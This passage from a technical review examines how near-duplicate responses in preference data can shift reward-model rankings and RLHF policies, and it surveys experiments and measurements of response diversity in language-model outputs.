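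Both datasets had 1,000 such comparisons, but the researchers added "restaurants" to the list of topics for the second. The annotators' instructions didn't change, so the annotators had no separate opinion about restaurants and presumably judged those descriptions as they judged food. The two topics overlap heavily, and the paper's sample food description already mentions bistros and upscale restaurants. The conference version by Procaccia and colleagues gives manipulation and inadvertent repetition as possible causes of an unbalanced dataset. The Paris design resembles inadvertent repetition, as when a developer lists food and restaurants separately without noticing that they are nearly the same.

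The annotator population copies the preference cycle from the proof that the standard fit is not robust, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. Of the annotators, 40% are instructed to rank romance > art > food, 30% food > romance > art, and 30% art > food > romance. If every annotator always follows these instructions, the summed Borda scores are as follows (own arithmetic).

| Topic | Score with three topics | Score with "restaurants" added |
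|---|---|---|
| Romance | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Art | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Food | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The theory therefore predicts that romance has the highest average reward in the first dataset, which lacks the extra topic, and art in the second, which includes it. The reward models trained with the standard fit matched this prediction. Under the weighted fit, which gives crowded responses less weight, each topic's average reward was roughly the same in both datasets.

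The reward models were small networks with hidden layers of 32 units, which took as input an embedding of each description, reduced to 1,500 numbers. Unlike the responses in the theorems, each description appeared in only one comparison, so the network had to combine evidence from different texts on the same topic. This makes the test more realistic but perhaps not much harder, because even a network that had only memorized which descriptions won would give the highest average reward to the topic that won most often (own derivation). The result therefore confirms the Borda prediction for topic averages but shows little about how rewards generalize to new texts.

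The change of leader from romance to art is more likely a real effect than a fluke because it agrees with the theory. Procaccia and colleagues argue that the datasets are large enough for the change not to be due to chance alone, but the size of the datasets is weaker evidence than it looks. If the annotators always follow their instructions, the unpenalized fit should put romance ahead of art by 0.13 in the first dataset and art ahead of romance by 0.20 in the second. With 1,000 comparisons in each, the standard errors of these gaps are about 0.11 and 0.13, so newly generated datasets would show the same change of leader roughly four times in five (own arithmetic). The researchers averaged their results over 20 training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not the noise from drawing one particular set of comparisons.

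The weighted fit measures crowding within a chosen space of possible responses. Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube in the 1,500-dimensional embedding space and estimated each description's weight from 100,000 random points in the cube. With so many dimensions, a typical point in the cube is more than 10 units from every description, while two descriptions are at most 2 units apart if their embeddings have the usual length of 1. Near-copies still split a region between them, but the size of that region depends heavily on the direction of their cluster (own derivation). The researchers report similar results with another space that stays closer to the observed descriptions, which is somewhat reassuring.

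They make no claim about how often clones cause trouble in practice. They point out that a model asked only to describe Paris might give more balanced answers, without the sharp division into topics that their prompts created. They also suggest grouping similar responses into clusters, so that each cluster has many comparisons even if each response has only one.

### Three answers from GPT-4 against one from GPT-3.5

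In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested the vote splitting that occurs when annotators choose among several responses. They used one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, while GPT-4 added some information about Oppenheimer. They report that other prompts gave similar results.

GPT-4 also simulated the annotators. It was instructed to choose as someone who wanted to learn more about the question in 70% of cases, and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the other 30%. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, regardless of how many answers they saw.

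The researchers built two training sets of 800 queries each. The first had one answer per query from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4, while the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. They used each set to train a reward model based on PaLM 2 XXS, a small version of a 2023 Google language model, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They tested the reward models on the same 1,000 new pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4.

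The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the annotators about 70% of the time. This is about as good as possible without knowing which kind of annotator made the choice, because always favouring GPT-4 also gives 70%. The reward model trained on sets of four agreed less than half the time. Since the labels split 70–30 in favour of GPT-4, it must have scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher in most pairs (own arithmetic).

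Vote splitting causes this reversal, as it did with two concise messages and one verbose one. If the 70% splits evenly among the GPT-4 answers, each gets 23.3% of the choices, and the fitted reward for GPT-3.5's answer is 0.25 higher than for each GPT-4 answer (this report's calculation).

The paper's illustration of this mechanism contains a mistake, though it doesn't affect the experiment. In the illustration, an annotator picks the concise answer with probability 2/5 when there is one informative alternative, and the paper says the logit model would predict 2/3 with three informative alternatives. The correct prediction is 2/11. The probability of picking a concise answer would be 2/3 if there were three concise answers and one informative one (own arithmetic).

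The reversal depended on both the size of the majority and the mix of answers. With three similar answers against one, the theory predicts a reversal only if the majority is below 75%, and the simulated majority was about 70%. At 80%, the GPT-4 answers should have stayed ahead by 0.29. Using two answers from each model would also have prevented the reversal, because both sides would have split their votes equally, and the GPT-4 answers would have led by 0.85, the same as with pairs (own arithmetic). The experiment changed both the number of options and the balance between the two models, so a balanced set of four would have been a useful control.

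Both training sets drew on the same pool of 100 answers from each model, so the pairwise data also contained many versions of the same two answers. The reward model trained on pairwise data still ranked the two correctly, as the theory predicts when annotators compare pairs and there are only two distinct answers. Because the experiment had no third distinct answer, it couldn't show whether the copies would change the rank of one.

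### Red, green and blue in a full RLHF pipeline

The Paris and PaLM 2 experiments covered only the reward model. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also trained a policy, using the population in which two annotators rank R > G > B and three rank B > R > G. The prompt asked for a favourite colour. The reward model and the policy both started as copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model from 2024, without instruction tuning.

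Each dataset had 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, the researchers picked two colours and an annotator at random and recorded which colour the annotator ranked higher. They fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the policy against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy nearly always answered blue when only red and blue were available, but nearly always answered red when green was included.

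*Jackpot!* presents the three-colour result as a failure of majority rule, because three of the five annotators rank blue first. Reading green as a ranked clone of red is this report's interpretation. The paper defines a clone as an option that is quite similar to another and next to it in every voter's ranking. Green meets only the ranking condition, because "red" and "green" are clearly different answers. The experiment therefore tests what happens when one response always ranks just below another, not how a network treats two similar texts.

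The policy's near-certainty is little evidence of how large the reward gap is, because the researchers set the KL penalty's weight to zero. In another of their simulations, a very small gap was enough. In a population with a perfect three-way cycle of preferences, all the colours have the same Borda score, yet the RLHF policy gave all the probability to one of them, which happened to be green.

Chance probably doesn't explain the switch from blue to red, however. In the unpenalized fit, red is 0.31 ahead of blue when green is present, which is more than four standard errors with 2,048 comparisons. A KL penalty would have softened the switch but not prevented it. The table shows the optimal policy if the reference policy gives every available colour the same probability (own arithmetic).

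| β | Red and blue only | With green |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% red, 60% blue | 51% red, 38% blue, 11% green |
| 0.1 | 2% red, 98% blue | 96% red, 4% blue |

The researchers also changed the prompt between runs, listing only red and blue in the two-colour run and all three colours in the other. The change in preference data alone predicts the switch, but using the three-colour prompt in both runs would have isolated the effect of the data.

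The researchers also trained a policy with self-play preference optimization (SPO), which rewards an answer according to how often annotators prefer it to the policy's other current answers. Blue is the majority favourite with or without green, and this policy chose it nearly every time in both cases.

The comparison between SPO and PPO isn't entirely even. The SPO policy received win rates calculated directly from the dataset, while PPO used a trained reward model. The researchers also trained the SPO policy for 30 epochs instead of 4, and made 10% of each batch a uniform sample of the three colours to keep it exploring. These differences could explain smoother training, but not why PPO favoured red, since red also has the highest reward under an exact Bradley–Terry fit.

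### Indirect evidence from other training runs

Some more recent work has varied the repetition in preference data for practical reasons rather than to study clones. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a technical report on the Ling language models, describes an attempt to improve DPO by adding repeated prompts with varied responses, which the researchers hoped would help the model explore. Performance fell slightly compared with the original dataset, and they advise against repeating prompts. But varied responses to one prompt need not be near-duplicates, so this result concerns the range of prompts as much as the range of answers.

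*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of building preference pairs for a model that writes sonnets. The measure was chrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences with a reference text on a scale of 0 to 100. With 65 pairs, DPO raised the score by 0.28 points over the fine-tuned starting model. With 325 pairs from 65 prompts, which used slightly different rejected continuations, DPO did not improve on the starting model at any stage of training.

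Both runs started from a score of 41.46 (own arithmetic), so using five times as many pairs removed a small gain. The study attributes this to repeating a narrow set of prompts, which it says made training unstable. But a difference of 0.28 points is too small to be strong evidence, and five times as many pairs also means more updates in each pass through the data. The outcome is best read as a null result, in which adding slightly different rejected responses did not help. chrF also doesn't measure whether DPO moved probability between versions of an answer, which is what the theory of clones is about.

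*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a separate reward model to check the labels in several DPO datasets and found a fair number of pairs in which the rejected response scored higher than the chosen one. It suggests that near-identical responses may weaken the training signal in HelpSteer, one of those datasets. Checking labels can't establish this, because a weak signal could also come from careless annotation or from the way HelpSteer's separate ratings are averaged. Training with and without the near-identical pairs would test the explanation directly.

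*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) addresses repeated comparisons in public rankings of language models, where a Bradley–Terry fit gives each model one score. It proposes a similarity measure between prompts and responses, so that many similar comparisons count for less than they would separately. This resembles the weighted fit in the Paris study but is meant for a different problem. Because a leaderboard compares whole models, repeating one kind of prompt can favour a model that is good at it, even if annotators agree completely.

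### Simulated annotators, single prompts and designed populations

When annotators are simulated, the setup determines in advance which kind of clone two texts are, although an experiment should measure this. In the Paris study, the instructions told annotators to care about topics, so two descriptions of food were equivalent by the only criterion given. In the colour simulations, every annotator strictly preferred red to green because the researchers wrote the rankings that way. A language model acting as an annotator could also choose the same wording every time for reasons that no human annotator shares, which would turn approximate clones into ranked ones.

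The results are also uncertain because models judged their own writing. The same model wrote and judged the descriptions of Paris, and GPT-4 judged its own answers against those of GPT-3.5. Judges that recognize or favour their own style could make disagreement look more orderly than it would be among people. In the PaLM 2 experiment, however, the share of GPT-4 choices closely matched the share of instructions asking for an informative answer, so the instructions probably mattered more than any such bias.

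Each reward model in the three experiments learned from only one prompt. All its comparisons were among the same few answers, so a clone could shift the rewards of the others. Many real preference datasets instead have thousands of prompts with only one pair of responses each. Such a prompt has no third response, so a near-duplicate can affect other rewards only through the parameters that the network shares across prompts. A stock refusal that appears under hundreds of prompts might have this effect, but the experiments can't show its size or direction.

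Finally, the experiments used populations in which a reversal was either certain or likely. For a rough comparison, suppose each annotator in a large group ranks three responses, a, b and c, at random, with all six orders equally likely, and always chooses the response they ranked higher. Adding one exact clone of c then reverses the order of a and b in about 6% of such groups, and adding very many clones does so in about 20% (own derivation). Even these reversals mostly involve near-ties, because random rankings put every win rate close to 50%. Real annotators agree more about which answers are bad, which should make reversals rarer, but larger pools of responses create more opportunities for them.

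A more informative experiment would start from real human choices. Researchers could take prompts with at least three clearly different answers, collect win rates for every pair, and have people compare paraphrases of one answer with all the others. They could then train reward models and DPO policies on the same data with one, two or ten versions of that answer, and measure the reward gaps between the unchanged answers. For the policies, they would also need to sum the probabilities of all versions of the paraphrased answer.

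## Measurements of how often near-duplicates occur

Exact clones can reverse the order of two other answers in ordinary preference data only if the prompt has at least three distinct answers, some answers have more versions than others, and the trailing answer does better against the cloned answer than the leading answer does. If every answer had five versions in the pool, each response would face the same mix of opponents as it would with one version of each, so repetition alone would not reverse the order.

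### How many distinct answers a model gives

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per prompt from each of 20 language models. All 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?", allow many good answers. They treated two answers as equivalent if a user who had seen one would gain little from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

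On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.88 and the small Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.74. All five GPT-4o answers that the paper prints for the car question recommend the same Toyota. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Larger models often gave fewer distinct answers than smaller ones in the same family. One likely cause is post-training, which narrows a model's answers, as Dierking and colleagues note. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to become a larger source of variation in rewards as models get better at paraphrasing.

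The counts depend on a classifier that the researchers trained on 1,000 pairs they labelled themselves. On 100 further pairs, it matched their labels 79% of the time according to the main text, or 71% according to the appendix. The procedure checks each new answer against every group found so far, so these errors can add up. If the classifier misclassified 20% of pairs independently, ten equivalent answers would count as about 2.0 distinct ones on average, and ten different answers as about 5.5 (own arithmetic). Some of the measured averages lie outside this range, so the errors must be rarer than that or tend to occur together. Still, the true differences between models may be larger than reported.

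The number of distinct answers is also a poor measure of how uneven the groups are. Three distinct answers among ten could mean groups of 4, 3 and 3, or of 8, 1 and 1. Very strong repetition can prevent reversals by leaving no third answer to affect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ten samples contained an average of 1.76 distinct answers per prompt, so at most 38% of prompts can have had three or more (own arithmetic). On the other prompts, near-duplicates would mainly produce noisy comparisons between versions of the same answer.

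### Similar embeddings, different ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition by the cosine similarity between responses' embeddings, without sorting answers into groups. This similarity is 1 for identical texts and usually near 0 for unrelated ones. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real users. Across the 25 models they focus on, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

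Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, so sampling from several models doesn't guarantee distinct answers. Word-for-word repeats do occur in short answers, although Procaccia and colleagues thought them unlikely. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models produced the same nine words.

A similarity of 0.8 isn't good evidence that two responses are near-duplicates. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity between responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. To identify different ideas, they clustered the embeddings and, separately, had a language model label each response's core idea from its text.

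| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (clustering) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (language-model labels) | 0.70 | 20% |

Merging every pair above 0.8 would therefore merge a fifth to a third of the pairs that express different ideas. The overlap also matters for methods that weight responses by distance, such as the weighted fit of Procaccia and colleagues. For embeddings of length 1, a similarity of 0.72 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.75, and a similarity of 0.8 to a distance of 0.63 (own arithmetic), so two responses with different ideas are only slightly further apart than two typical responses from one model.

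Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that response pairs in the Hivemind study exceed 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as pairs that express different ideas, so some of the repetition is real. The ratio is rough, because the Hivemind figure comes from runs with a different sampling method and may count averages per prompt instead of individual pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also object that nobody measured how repetitive people would be on the same prompts. That gap is serious for an argument about human creativity, but it matters less for reward estimates, because ten versions of the river metaphor change the mix of opponents whether or not people would have written them too.

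### How uneven the groups are

Schaeffer and colleagues also provide some direct evidence on group sizes. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, record what each response compared time to. Of the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. Of 2,150 responses from the older models in the Hivemind study, 90% included a river and 4.5% included a thief, the next most common comparison.

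With 85% of responses comparing time to a river, at most 11% of random sets of four responses would contain three different comparisons (own calculation). But time was among the least diverse of the twelve topics tested. Across all twelve, the most common idea made up 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

The most common idea's share fell from 48% to 34–35% when the prompt asked for a poet's startling imagery or told the model to avoid the obvious metaphor. An increase from 34–35% to 48% changes the mix of opponents about as much as adding one clone to a pool of four (own arithmetic, assuming the other ideas shrink in proportion). This suggests that an incidental choice of prompt can have the same effect as a clone, but the comparison is uncertain because the labelling model could not classify 39–45% of the responses to the reworded prompts, up from 20% with the original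 wording.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found an even larger effect when they grouped responses by the values they expressed. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each response was, for instance, more traditional or more secular than a balanced answer to the same prompt. When models generated four responses independently, only 15% of the sets included a traditional response. If every response had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%. When they asked a model to write four responses with diverse values together, 60% of the sets included a traditional response, so at least 15% of all the responses were traditional (own arithmetic).

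Negatively correlated sampling makes near-duplicates rarer, and it made fine-tuning much better at learning less common values. But the responses in a set are no longer independent draws, so the Borda result may not hold.

### Equivalent to a user, equal to an annotator

None of these groupings exactly matches a clone class, because clones are defined by how annotators value them. If a user asks for the roll of an imaginary die, 14 and 17 are different answers, and a second roll may be useful. But annotators have no reason to prefer either number, so the two responses are exact clones. Conversely, the NoveltyBench rule ignores differences in style, tone and length, which annotators may care about, so two answers with the same content can have quite different win rates.

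Jiang and colleagues had 25 annotators rate each of 15 responses to 50 prompts, then compared the ratings with scores from reward models. The scores agreed less well with the ratings among responses of similar quality. The researchers conclude that reward models give diverging scores to responses that people consider equally good. This may be true, but the agreement would fall even for a good reward model, since correlations shrink when the ratings cover a narrower range. Measuring the reward gaps between equally rated responses would be a more direct test.

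### One comparison per response

The theorems about fitted rewards assume that annotators compare each response with many others. However, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a typical preference dataset compares each response only once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons requires at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Public leaderboards have enough data to do this. In the one the paper describes, 130 language models averaged over 26,000 comparisons each.

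If each response has its own reward, N/2 unconnected pairs determine almost nothing about those rewards, and adding a near-duplicate in a new pair would leave the existing rewards unchanged, because no existing response is compared with it.

In practice, the reward model's shared parameters connect the pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings can learn accurate win probabilities from such data if the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding. Their proof assumes that a single reward underlies everyone's choices, so it doesn't cover disagreements between annotators that no single reward can represent.

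Grouping responses by content shows how the theorems can become relevant again. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of time metaphors, each text is new, and 85% of the texts are about rivers, 10% about thieves and 5% about weavers. No text appears twice, but the groups meet repeatedly (own arithmetic):

| Groups compared | Expected comparisons |
|---|---|
| River with river | 723 |
| River with thief | 170 |
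| River with weaver | 85 |
| Thief with weaver | 10 |
| Thief with thief, or weaver with weaver | 13 |

If a reward model gives all the texts in a group the same score, comparisons within the group add only a constant to the loss. The win-rate equation then holds for groups, each weighted by its total share of the sampled texts (own derivation). River metaphors therefore dominate the comparisons for every text, even though no river metaphor appears more than once. The Paris experiment worked the same way.

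This reconnects the data only when a prompt has many comparisons, or when the same kind of answer, such as a stock refusal, appears under many prompts. The figures below show that most datasets have little data per prompt. Most of these figures come from a comparison by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, who built the Community Alignment dataset with negatively correlated sampling. Infinity-Chat is the dataset from the Hivemind study.

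| Dataset | Recorded choices | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 1 per prompt |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1 per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | At least 10 per prompt, for 2,582 prompts |
| Infinity-Chat | 12,500 | 25 per pair of responses |

These figures don't show how many responses to a prompt are near-identical, or how many duplicates developers removed before training. Sampling studies can't provide these numbers either, because developers may filter the samples before annotators see them.

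### Whether annotators' win rates cross

Win rates don't necessarily cross when disagreement is high. If everyone chose at random between every pair, disagreement would be as high as possible, but every win rate would be 50% and adding clones would change nothing. Checking for a crossing requires the win rates of two answers against the same third answer.

In Infinity-Chat, 25 annotators judged each of ten pairs of responses for 50 prompts and were often split. Even where two pairs share a response, 25 annotators are too few to detect a moderate crossing. In the three-type population, where adding one clone of c puts b ahead of a, b's win rate against c is 19 percentage points higher than a's. With 25 annotators per pair, the standard error of that difference is 14 points. The difference would reach two standard errors with about 54 annotators per pair (own arithmetic, assuming separate annotators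 for each pair).

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries. For each prompt, people chose among responses at either end of a value scale, a balanced response and a default answer from Llama 3.3. Each prompt received about 5,000 choices (own arithmetic). People differed widely in the values they preferred.

A clone can change which response ranks first even when people disagree only along a single scale and majority preferences contain no cycle. Suppose 56% of people rank the responses secular > balanced > traditional, 34% traditional > balanced > secular, and 10% balanced > traditional > secular. The secular response beats each of the others by 56% to 44% and leads the balanced one by 1.62 to 1.60 in summed Borda score. Adding one exact clone of the traditional response puts the balanced response ahead, 2.26 to 2.18. Anyone on this scale who prefers the secular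 response to the traditional one also prefers the balanced response to the traditional one, so clones of one extreme can only help the middle against the other extreme (own derivation).

In this example, the crossing is the 10% of people who like the balanced response best and the secular one least. The survey recorded only first choices, so it can't show which of the people who picked the balanced response liked the secular one least.

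The survey's main analysis leaves out every choice of the Llama answer, which can skew the results when that answer resembles another option. For example, if half the population preferred a secular response but half of those people picked a secular-sounding Llama answer, the secular share would appear to be 33% (own arithmetic). The researchers also provide results that include the Llama answer.

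None of these studies fits rewards to the same human choices under different group sizes, so they don't show how much near-duplicates shift rewards in practice. Measuring this on a random sample of prompts would take 50 or more annotators for each pair of groups. Researchers could then fit the rewards once with the group sizes that sampling produced and once with equal sizes.
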